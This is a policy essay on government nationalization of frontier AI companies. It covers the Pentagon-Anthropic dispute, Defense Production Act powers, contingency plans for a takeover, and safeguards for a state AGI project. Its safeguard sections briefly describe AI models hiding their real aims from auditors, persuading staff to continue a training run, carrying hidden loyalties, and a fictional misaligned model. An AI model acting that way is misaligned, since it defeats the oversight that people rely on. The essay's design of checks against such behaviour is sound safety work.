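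## Whether planning for state control makes it more likely

Advocates who prepare for a state project hope to make it safer if it comes, but their preparation could also help bring it about. Leicht warned of this in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* in 2025, a week after Hendrycks and colleagues published *Superintelligence Strategy*. He uses "securitisation" to mean moving decisions about AI from civilian and commercial circles to the national security agencies. A state AGI project would be an extreme case.

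### How a plan could bring about a project

A plan for state control can draw the attention of officials who had not thought about it. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum post from March 2025, distinguishes telling the government how powerful a controlled AGI would be from telling it that AGI might escape control. A memo on how to run a state project conveys how powerful AGI would be, even if its author cares only about the danger.

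So far, though, models and incidents seem to have drawn more attention than plans. In February 2025, eight months after Aschenbrenner's essay, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* says a new frontier model made the administration reconsider. Leicht's August 2026 essay *Locked Down* says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became involved because small banks were worried about cyberattacks. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made nationalization a public topic, after years in which mainly people in AI safety and people with security clearances had discussed it.

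Planning can also make a takeover respectable. Once prominent people treat it as likely, smaller groups rewrite their proposals to fit, and the debate moves from whether security agencies should run AI to how they should do it. Leicht notes that many of the people predicting a takeover stand to gain from one. Large developers could shut out newer rivals by becoming entrenched defence contractors. Safety advocates may hope that Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product would agree to make a strategic weapon safer. Planning's effect on the debate is hard to measure, because people would also talk more about security if AI were becoming more important to it.

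Officials in a hurry may choose whatever option someone has already worked out. Harris and Harris spent a year on how to set up and secure a superintelligence project, and a frightened administration could start from their work. But officials need little outside help with the legal part of a takeover. Leicht suggests that anyone with a free afternoon, a language model and copies of the export rules and the Defense Production Act could work out how a president might take control, and he is sure that someone on President Biden's National Security Council did. He leaves the most aggressive versions out of his essay so as not to encourage them. If they are as easy to find as he says, leaving them out does little to keep officials from finding them. A chain of command that can stop a dangerous training run is harder to improvise, so publishing a design for one would probably do more to improve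 a state project than to encourage it.

Companies may also start to act as if a takeover were certain. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, predicted in June 2026 that full nationalization would come within two years, and said he had been warning AI executives for six months, according to The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026). An executive who believed him might offer the government shares or a veto over releases to get better terms, and each concession would make the next step easier. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman discussed public ownership that same month with Sanders, whose bill would give a public fund half the stock of the largest AI companies, with votes and board seats. Those talks were about sharing the profits of AI, however, and do not show that Altman expected a takeover. Leicht has better evidence of companies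 giving way, describing developers who obeyed informal requests from officials without legal authority because they feared something worse. But those developers were reacting to the government's conduct, and would have had the same fear if no advocate had written a plan.

### Talk of catastrophe

A developer might invite nationalization merely by describing its own product as dangerous. Karp said something close to this in March 2026, arguing that companies that expect to take everyone's white-collar job and also refuse to help the military should expect to lose their technology to the state, according to a quote in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

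David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI czar in May, attacked nationalization in a post on 5 June, writing that it would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward", according to Fortune. In September he criticized the companies' warnings, saying in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that developers should make their products safe or step aside for people who can, and should not be "making the public afraid that they're doing a bad job". On this view, a chief executive who says he cannot control his product gives the government a reason to take it from him.

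Sacks is a technology investor who thinks the fears are overblown, so he would want the companies to talk less about catastrophe in any case. His argument is still a fair warning to advocates, who cannot control which remedy a frightened official will choose. But the alarm of September 2026 did not lead to nationalization. Trump responded by dismissing calls for stronger guardrails. Silence would also do harm if the warnings are true, because officials would learn of the danger from an accident.

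### When planning is worth the risk

Whether planning does more good than harm depends on how much it improves a state project and how much more likely it makes one. Let *p* be the chance of a state project if nobody plans for it, Δ*p* the amount planning adds to that chance, and Δ*V* the amount planning improves the project. Let *D* be the value of an unimproved project minus the value of private development (*S* − *M* in the first section), so *D* is negative if the unimproved project would be worse than private development.

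Without planning, a project happens with chance *p* and changes the value of the outcome by *D*, so its expected effect is *p* × *D*. With planning, the chance rises to *p* + Δ*p* and the effect of a project becomes *D* + Δ*V*. Multiplying these and subtracting *p* × *D* gives the gain from planning:

*p* × Δ*V* + Δ*p* × (*D* + Δ*V*)

The left-hand part is the benefit when the government would have started a project anyway. The right-hand part covers projects that happen only because someone planned for them. These projects also have the better design, but they may still be worse than private development.

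This example sets *p* at 0.3 and *D* at −20 and leaves out the cost of the work. The numbers are illustrative and not anyone's estimates.

| Improvement (Δ*V*) | Benefit to projects that would happen anyway | Value of each extra project | Planning pays until Δ*p* reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | −18 | about 0.033 |
| 10 | 3 | −10 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 6 | 0 | no limit |

If planning improves a project by 10 points, it is worth doing unless it doubles the chance of a project, from 30 to 60 percent. If it improves a project by only 2 points, a rise from 30 to just over 33 percent cancels the benefit. **So a plan that officials would mostly ignore once they had started a project can easily do more harm than good.**

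Planning for a project is no safer when the project seems unlikely. With an improvement of 2 points, planning is no longer worthwhile once it raises the chance of a project by a ninth, whatever the initial chance. If the initial chance is 5 percent, the limit is an increase of about half a percentage point. Nor is a single memo safer because it changes the chance very little, since it will not improve the project much either.

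The sign of *D* matters a great deal, because someone who thinks a state project would be better than private development gains from both parts of the formula and has no reason to worry about encouraging such a project. Δ*p* can also be negative, since a detailed plan might show a president how expensive and slow a project would be, or offer a milder measure that deals with the immediate worry. An advocate who opposes a state project would then benefit from both a lower chance of one and a better design if it happened anyway.

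### From Aschenbrenner's essay to the commission

Nobody has measured Δ*p*, but one possible case of influence is partly documented. In a June 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project. Lawfare, which covers national security law, published a response, and Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, shared the essay online. Then, in November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund such a project.

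Many safety advocates assumed that the essay had led to the recommendation. In the forum discussion *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), the commenter akash thought the essay had probably been influential. Another, Habryka, doubted that Aschenbrenner would have written it without the ideas and mentors he found among people working on AI safety. A third had spent the day crying and wrote that "we contributed to this". None of them cited a draft or a commissioner's statement that connected the essay to the recommendation.

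The commission's own account points to other origins as well. The chapter that contains the recommendation, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), draws on a February 2024 hearing, consultations with experts and open-source research. The hearing took place about four months before the essay appeared, though the commissioners and their experts had time to read the essay before November. Harris and Harris also say that people in Silicon Valley had already discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, was also an adviser to Palantir's chief executive (Martina and Tong, 2024), so he could have come across the idea through the defence industry.

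If the essay influenced the commission, it probably did so by making a state project respectable, since the commission adopted little of its design. The commission asked for the Pentagon's top priority rating for AI supplies, but Martina and Tong noted that it gave no specific investment strategies. Its recommendation also does not specify who could halt the project, the kind of detail safety advocates would most want to add.

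Influence on the commission is therefore plausible but only assumed. Two years after the commission's recommendation, the United States still had no publicly known state AGI project. Even the most widely read plan has had no visible effect on whether a project exists, which suggests that Δ*p* for an ordinary policy paper is small. It could still grow in a crisis, when officials would be looking for a plan to copy.

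### The dispute over inevitability

If a state project is certain to happen, planning for it cannot make it more likely, so Δ*p* is zero. People who plan for state control therefore have a motive to believe it is coming.

Sceptics of a new Manhattan Project often compare AI with electricity. Every tank and missile factory depends on electric power, yet the American government never put the whole power industry under secret military command. It buys power like other customers and guards the designs of its weapons. If AI becomes a similar general input that armed forces combine with their own data and equipment, the government could buy models in the same way and guard the weapons it designs with them. The comparison fails if a single AI system could plan a war or design a new weapon without much help, because the model itself would then be worth guarding.

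In 2025 Leicht added political reasons for doubt. Private investors were already funding American AI, and American companies were ahead, so a takeover would have spent public money and lost the government political support for no clear gain. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build computing power for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses, though he could easily have given a military justification. Leicht did not rule out securitisation, but he thought it would be hard to reverse and asked people who disliked it to stop calling it inevitable.

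*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* takes the opposite view of how likely state control is. It expects governments to seek control once they see AGI as a route to power, perhaps beginning with a few officials who visit each developer and ask to be kept informed. It expresses much less confidence that this would be good. The post describes publicising the reasons for control as one of the few "levers" that advocates have, and asks for careful analysis before anyone uses it. Doing the analysis first is sensible, though the post itself already publicises those reasons to some extent.

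Writers who forecast soft nationalization sometimes say they are describing what the government may do, not recommending it. This disclaimer is honest, but it doesn't change the effect of the forecast, since officials can use a list of possible measures whatever its author intended. The contents of the list matter more, because a list of audits, security rules and limits on customers might persuade officials that they can get what they need without merging the companies.

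By August 2026 Leicht had changed his mind about the forecast, and wrote of securitisation that "this will happen". He explains that dangerous models and a run of incidents gave officials strong reasons to intervene, and he does not blame the people who had predicted it. This counts somewhat against his earlier theory, since the trend he feared seems to have had causes other than those predictions. But he was describing delayed releases, restrictions on customers and a growing role for the intelligence agencies. A government can do all of that without building AGI itself, so his new view is a reason to raise the probability of soft nationalization much more than the probability of a state project.

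### Open plans, private plans and plans for any outcome

Publishing a plan lets engineers, lawyers and political opponents find its mistakes, and lets officials of any later administration use it. But the advocate can no longer control who reads it. An official might copy the section on taking over data centres and skip the one on independent oversight, and Chinese officials might take the plan as a sign of American intentions.

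Keeping the plan private reduces that risk but probably makes the plan worse, because fewer people check it. The risk of supplying a ready design also remains, since a private plan is meant to be handed to officials at the right moment. The plan may also leak, which could damage the group that wrote it. Sacks has already spoken of a "doomer industrial complex", according to Platformer, and a secret plan for a federal takeover would seem to prove him right. Companies might stop sharing information with the group, and legislators might wonder what else it was hiding.

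In this example with made-up numbers, *p* stays at 0.3 and *D* at −20. An open plan that improves a project by 10 points and adds 10 percentage points to its probability is worth 2. A private plan that improves it by 6 points and adds 2 percentage points is worth about 1.5. If the private plan also has a 20 percent chance of leaking, and a leak would subtract 5 points because of lost trust, its value falls to about 0.5. Secrecy would look better if officials were very likely to misuse a published plan. A group can limit the harm from a leak by saying openly that it does this work, who pays for it and which principles it follows, and withholding only the details that would help someone carry out a takeover.

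Some preparations are useful whether or not the government takes over. Leicht recommends protecting whistleblowers, building up independent evaluators, keeping civilian agencies involved, and creating a body to investigate AI incidents, like the one that investigates plane crashes. He also wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, because laws written after a shock tend to give the president more power. If work of this kind improves both a state project and private development by 2 points, then with the same *p* and *D* it is worth doing unless it raises the chance of a state project by more than 10 percentage points. For a plan that improves only the state project by 2 points, the limit is about 3 percentage points. Independent evaluators may also make a takeover less likely, because officials could no longer say that only the intelligence agencies have the necessary expertise.

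These general measures, such as an evaluator's contract, leave open who may use the model weights immediately after a seizure, and whether a training run should continue while the new managers find out what is being trained.

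## Preparing for a sudden government takeover of an AI company

A president could try to take control of a frontier developer within days, before Congress had debated it or anyone had agreed who would run the company. Advocates who want to prepare for this can learn from the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, although it stopped well short of a takeover.

### What could set off a takeover

The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington towards direct control. A model might cross a widely recognised threshold, for example by making biological engineering much easier. Officials might learn about a major training run too late to evaluate it. The armed forces might depend on a model so heavily that they demand guaranteed access and the right to override its developer. Or China might make a breakthrough that threatens the American advantage.

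In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called Anthropic's Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it is good at finding and patching software flaws, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Theft of weights could also lead officials to treat a model as a matter of national security. Wiblin suggests that China may now have fuller access to American frontier models than the American government has. If officials confirmed that, they would have an obvious reason to post their own guards at AI companies.

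The trigger people predict most often for a takeover is probably a major AI incident. But the incidents of summer 2026 led to task forces and a voluntary accord, so an incident would have to be much worse to lead to a takeover, or coincide with something else, such as a war, when judges allow the government more freedom.

Trouble at a company might be enough to prompt government intervention, even without any danger from AI. In November 2026, while a scandal was dragging down the stock market, Pentagon leaders reportedly discussed using the Defense Production Act to pressure the chip company Nvidia into bringing back Jensen Huang as chief executive. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, which relays a Washington Post story, cites three anonymous people. A Pentagon official denied that the talks took place. If the story is true, within one weekend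 senior officials considered using emergency powers to influence who ran a company.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract barred the military from using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon accepted these limits at first, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On Tuesday 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until Friday to agree. Hegseth said that otherwise he would use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein's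 *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) analyses this threat.

Anthropic refused, and the government never issued the order under the Act. Instead, Hegseth announced that Friday that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He signed the formal determination four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The designation let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and tell other contractors to stop using Claude in Pentagon work. It gave officials no say over Anthropic's staff, weights or computers. Rozenshtein points out that the designation fits badly with the earlier threat, which assumed that the military could not do without Claude.

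Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had been punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about the use of AI. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 law about security risks in federal purchasing. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought the government did not have to show malice, and that it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges also resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because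 national security was at stake. They excused the lack of notice as urgent because the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

The government could use the same reasoning against any frontier developer, because they all train their own models and can update them. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. News coverage up to 3 December mentioned no decision, and the designation was still in force.

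The government moved from threat to formal determination in a week, but the rulings on whether it had acted lawfully came five and six months later. An outside group that started looking for lawyers or technical advisers after the Tuesday meeting would have been too late to influence what happened on Friday.

The Pentagon did not get Claude without the restrictions, and Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business. But Hegseth was in a strong position because other leading companies had reportedly accepted his terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, as saying that officials can sometimes get what they want merely because they might have the legal power to compel it. The Pentagon still needed Anthropic more than the label implied. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says the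 military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In November Michael said the Pentagon no longer used it for war activities.

The dispute is a poor guide to how employees would react to a takeover, because no official tried to give them orders. A better guide is OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Employees of a seized company could also threaten to leave, but that might carry less weight with a president than with a board afraid of losing the company.

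### How far the law would let a president go

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president prioritise and compel contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Agencies routinely use the priority power, but Baker found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are unclear.

Rozenshtein applies these powers to two possible demands on Anthropic. If the government asked for the existing Claude without the contractual limits, he thinks the broad wording on allocation would slightly favour the government. If it asked Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the model's own refusals, Anthropic would have a better case, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Forced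 retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts regard training as expression. Even if the government won both arguments, it would get a product but would not run the company. The allocation power might let officials redirect a developer's computing capacity, which would come closer to a takeover.

The president must make certain findings before using Title I, including that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House bill, which passed its committee by 41 votes to 0, would also confine the main power to declared emergencies and disasters. This would be a modest limit, because the president can declare a national emergency himself. The Act also lapses from time to time, most recently in October and November 2025. It was due to expire again on 30 September 2026, but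 Congress extended it in a stopgap funding law, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. Trump used another part of the Act for oil projects on 22 October.

Title II of the Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War. He did not use Title II because his lawyers thought its requisition procedure was too slow. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he could not seize the mills without authority from Congress. A president who seized an AI company outright today would have even less statutory support than Truman had. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling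 of September 2026 suggests that some judges will be generous to a president who can point to any statute that roughly fits.

Emergency economic powers would not let the president take over an American AI company. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets him restrict dealings in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. If China stole a developer's model weights, he could use the Act to cut the developer off from foreign customers or investors. The Act allows confiscation only in connection with armed hostilities or an attack on the United States, and only of property belonging to the foreign countries or people involved. The Supreme Court has also struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which relied on the Act, and Rozenshtein takes the ruling as a sign that courts distrust sweeping claims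 of power based on vague statutory wording.

If the government took over a company, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay just compensation, normally the market price. Anthropic's share offering in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about fifty times the $30.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for all Defense Production Act work in fiscal 2027. But the price might not stay that high. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, describes how investigations and threats could lower a company's value until it accepted a rescue in exchange for board seats. Because the shareholders would have agreed to the deal, a claim for compensation would be much harder to win.

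Congress could also pass a new law permitting seizure, and jhallard assumes that it would if the stakes were high enough. That is less likely while Trump is president, because he would need many Democratic votes. Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, according to Wiblin. An administration in a hurry is therefore more likely to exclude a company from contracts or impose export controls. Michael has vowed to use export controls on AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

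### The takeover that officials consider in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is fiction written to make its authors' forecasts concrete. In the story, China steals the weights of the leading American developer, OpenBrain. The White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. Officials also draw up plans to use the Defense Production Act to move computing power from rival companies to OpenBrain.

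In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks evidence that OpenBrain's newest model is misaligned. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but gives up after employees protest. It settles for a joint committee of officials and company leaders, who have to decide whether to keep using the model. The story has a different ending for each decision. In the ending where the committee slows down, the president does use the Act to give OpenBrain most of its rivals' computing power.

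AI 2027 is useful to someone writing a contingency plan, although it cannot show what real officials would do, because everyone's behavior in it is invented. In the story, officials never buy OpenBrain, and the outcome depends on a few people with access to the test results. A plan could do a lot of good just by influencing who those people are and what they read before they vote.

### What a contingency plan would contain

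Harris and Harris's recommendations are mainly for a project that the government would set up deliberately. The Cairo Review cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, which refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, as an early sign of contingency planning. A takeover within days would require much more specific instructions. Writing them unavoidably carries some risk that officials will use the plan as a reason to act.

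On the first day, officials would need advice from people who knew how the company's models behaved. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, already evaluates models from several developers under voluntary agreements, so its staff are an obvious choice. The plan should name perhaps ten advisers who have security clearances, have agreed to serve and own no shares in a rival developer. It should also name deputies, since some of the ten may be travelling or refuse to take part.

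The company's safety work should continue without a break, including the filters that block requests for help with biological weapons, the monitoring of AI agents inside the company's systems, and the engineers on call for emergencies. A new manager could accidentally switch off much of this by locking out everyone without a security clearance. The plan should also contain a draft exemption for foreign staff who run safety systems, to avoid a repeat of the June export-control directive.

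Officials would also have to decide whether to pause any training run in progress. Engineers can save a partly trained model and resume later, so a pause of a few days costs money but loses little work. Continuing a run that nobody in charge understands could be far worse. The default should therefore be to pause until someone who has read the latest safety test results approves a restart. For the first month, a senior safety researcher from the company and the government's chief technical adviser could each have the power to stop a run, but both would have to agree to restart it. Officials could put this rule into the first order they sign, though a lasting project would need stronger safeguards.

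If officials took over the company to get a model with fewer restrictions, they would probably want a retrained version quickly. In jhallard's scenario, the company objects that nobody fully understands how a model's refusals relate to its other abilities. Removing the refusals might change more than officials intended, so the plan should require the retrained model to pass the full set of safety tests, as a new model would, before anyone connects it to a weapon or an intelligence database.

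The government should spend most of the first week on keeping safety staff. It would have to tell them in writing what will happen to their pay, shares and visas. It should also identify any safety system that only one or two people can run, and pay a second team to learn it. Money may not be enough to keep staff because, as jhallard notes, many core researchers are already rich and care more about what they work on. A safety researcher who joined Anthropic because of its limits on military use is unlikely to stay for a bonus if the government has just removed those limits. Officials might have to promise to let such researchers work only on testing and security, and to let them report a danger to Congress without losing their jobs.

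Lawyers should have a separate challenge ready for each statute the government might use. Anthropic won in San Francisco and still lost its military business, because the government needed only one valid designation. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher whom Rozenshtein cites, expects a company that receives a Defense Production Act order to obey under protest, since disobedience is a crime, and to ask immediately for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days. But managers installed by the government could drop the company's lawsuit, so shareholders and employees need their own lawyers. They should also keep a dated record of who ordered what. In Anthropic's case, former officials argued that Hegseth announced his decision first and found the reasons afterwards, and the dates are their best evidence. A group that hopes to advise the new managers should probably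 leave the lawsuits to others.

By the end of the first month, the advisers should report to the president and congressional leaders on what the company was training, how its models performed in tests and which safety staff had left. The government could then decide whether to resume training, keep control for longer or give the company back. Truman could return the steel mills to their owners, but if a court ordered the government to return a model, nobody could be sure that an agency had not kept a copy. The plan should therefore require a log of every copy of the weights from the first hour.

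### What a seizure might destroy

Planning for a takeover may be pointless if the seized company soon has nothing worth controlling. jhallard argues that much of the knowledge behind a frontier model is in the heads of a few researchers, who often rely on judgement and luck because no reliable recipe exists. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so these researchers can leave for a rival. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each and, by early 2026, still had not caught up. Since hiring on that scale did not give Meta a leading team, a government probably could not keep one together by decree.

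jhallard's essay is a thought experiment about a company under growing government pressure. People stop working late, and retraining a model to meet a government demand takes twice as long as usual. Three or four key people then leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers. Investors and customers follow, and the government ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind. This should worry safety advocates, because the first people to leave would probably be the ones their contingency plan depends on.

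Models also become outdated quickly. jhallard thinks a seized model would fall behind other companies' best within about three months if the government did not improve it. Suppose a developer is 2 months ahead of its nearest American rival and 7 months ahead of China, and a takeover stops its progress for 3 months. It is then 1 month behind the rival and 4 months ahead of China. If it progresses at half its old speed from then on, China catches up after another 8 months, or 11 months after the seizure.

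The objection matters less if officials take over a company to stop a dangerous model rather than to use it. A model in storage can go out of date without harming anyone. Even then, the government would need people who could work out what had gone wrong and check whether other companies' models had the same fault.

jhallard also doubts that staff will keep this much power. Every frontier developer is trying to automate its own research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers may break under pressure, but one where 15 executives supervise mostly automated work would look more like an ordinary defence contractor, and the government has decades of experience in managing those. A president who waited until then could take over a company without losing much of what made it valuable. Employees who objected could still resign, but the company might hardly slow down without them.

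## Safety conditions for supporting a state AGI project

A president who seizes an AI company within days will not bargain with safety advocates, but advocates would have more time to negotiate over a state AGI project that Congress had to debate and fund. They could offer to endorse the bill, testify for it or encourage researchers to join the project, and ask for safeguards in return. This trade is worth making only if the safeguards still work years later, when the project no longer needs the advocates' support.

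### Seven safety features

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a detailed set of safeguards, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She assumes that the US government has brought AGI development into a single project under its direct control, perhaps by using the Defense Production Act to reserve so much computing power that nobody else can train a frontier model. She takes no position on whether this is likely or desirable, but advocates could make her safeguards conditions of their support for such a project.

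She announces four priorities for the project's leaders but describes only three. She wants them to keep assessing how hard alignment is and whether researchers will solve it before AI becomes smarter than people. She also wants them to stay willing to give up the race if the evidence is discouraging. Finally, she wants them to plan from the start for what happens after AGI, including how the United States could use a decisive advantage without violence and without taking away other countries' sovereignty. She thinks this last task may prove impossible, in which case the leaders should turn to diplomacy.

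A government that started the project to beat China would not welcome evidence that it should stop. Several of the seven features are meant to make such evidence harder to miss or ignore.

**Reporting rules** guard against leaders hearing of a danger too late, since engineers will usually see it first. Engineers would report on a fixed schedule, and also whenever a model showed a listed ability or effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set multiple. That multiple was 2 in OpenAI's safety policy, 4 in Anthropic's and 6 in Google DeepMind's. A 64-fold increase would trigger six reports under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's. Urgent warnings would travel through a copy of CRITIC, the system that carries critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to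 less than one hour.

**Pause rules** are meant to prevent a dangerous training run from continuing while people look for someone with permission to stop it. Any member of the technical staff could call a duty officer, who would halt the run at once. The officer would have no contact with the model, so it could not persuade the officer to let the run continue. The caller would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a spy could abuse this power. Honest mistakes would cause little delay. If 500 people each wrongly stopped a run for an hour once every five years, the project would lose 100 hours a year, or a little over 1 percent of its time.

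**A board of civilian experts** would keep project leaders from approving their own risky decisions. Congress would give it the legal power to refuse approval. The technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low, before and after the first stage of training, before anyone in the project uses the model, and before the model gets access to more systems. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step. The board would judge only technical safety and leave strategy to others, so that it did not become too powerful.

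**Auditors** would try to break the project's safety methods, because a method can appear to work while a model hides its real aims. **A separate risk team** would estimate the chance of catastrophe but have no say in whether to go ahead, because people who want to proceed may underestimate the danger.

**An intelligence and planning office** would make the project less likely to race against an imaginary rival, as the Manhattan Project did for a time. The office would be separate from the people building AGI, because they would have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress. It would also prepare for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, Chinese AGI, stolen model weights, and a coup attempt from inside the project.

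**A verification project**, perhaps at Sandia National Laboratories, would prepare for the possibility that both countries wanted to stop but neither could verify that the other had. Inspectors can measure how far a nuclear plant has enriched its uranium, but computation leaves no such physical trace on chips, so engineers would have to build monitoring into them.

**A plan for automated research** is meant to stop AI systems from doing research faster than people can supervise it. If AI made research 30 times faster, work that once needed 100 human reviewers might need 3,000. Hastings-Woodhouse would set a hard limit on the speed-up.

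She also believes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025. She acknowledges that a project following her rules would therefore probably have to pause. This is the hardest part to persuade officials to accept, because nobody knows how long the pause would last.

### Further conditions

Forethought suggests limiting what a single project may do. The project could carry out only safety testing and the first stage of training, while private companies adapted its models and sold access to them. A law could also stop it from buying advertisements, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. These limits would make it harder for the project to turn a lead in AI into political influence.

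Forethought's report on coups also recommends oversight by congressional committees, courts and ideally allied governments, with members of all major parties receiving information. Inspectors general, who investigate government departments from within, already have some of the powers needed, including the power to issue subpoenas. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the public can read most of each report within 60 days.

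Hastings-Woodhouse would give each approach to alignment its own team because nobody knows which approach will work. Forethought would also use separate teams, but would give them control of different stages of development so that nobody acting alone could secretly alter a model.

To find hidden loyalties, outside auditors would need to see the model's internals, training data, code and full history of code changes. After training, the project could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights and store it in several places. A later mismatch would show that someone had altered the model. The audit has to happen before the fingerprint is taken, because the fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty the model already had.

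Whistleblower law needs changing too. Current law protects employees of government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An engineer who reports a 5 percent chance that a model will escape might not meet that standard. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

A rule on when to stop training needs thresholds that engineers can measure, such as whether a model can guide an amateur through making and using a biological weapon. The project would have to report a model's ability well before it reached the threshold for a halt. A commenter on Forethought's paper about a single project proposes a stricter rule, under which the project would inspect each new AI carefully, use the aligned ones for alignment research, and build no more until it was confident that the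 next would be aligned.

Offering verification would let other states check that the project was keeping to an agreed limit. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that this is affordable, because about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and monitoring devices might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new one. However, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes the full text of a possible treaty, concedes that the treaty would give up the American lead and that verification might leak sensitive information.

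### Who would enforce the conditions

Each condition needs someone to enforce it, and the enforcer needs information that the project may prefer to withhold. The table shows whether each condition meets both requirements.

| Condition | Who enforces it | With what information | Against whom | If the president ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board approval for large training runs | The board, through the courts | Safety cases, test results, electricity use | Project managers | The board sues, but judges may defer to him on national security |
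| Rule on when to stop training | The duty officer and the board | Tests for dangerous abilities | Engineers and managers | Staff can refuse to restart a run, and he can replace them |
| Limits on the project's powers | Auditors and Congress | Accounts and contracts | Project leaders | Congress can cut funding, probably months later |
| Access for Congress and courts | Committees and judges | Project records and independent technical advice | Officials who withhold records | A long court fight, during which the project continues |
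| Several independent teams | Senior scientists on each team | Each other's code and results | Anyone who tries to alter a model alone | He can merge the teams |
| Whistleblower protection | Inspectors general and courts | The whistleblower's testimony and documents | Managers who retaliate | The whistleblower may lose a job, but the warning is out |
| Outside checks for hidden loyalties | Independent auditors | Weights, training data, code and change records | Whoever trains the model | He can shut the auditors out, and they can tell the public |
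| Verification for other states | Foreign governments | Devices on chips, inspections, satellite images | The US government | Other states can resume their own programmes |

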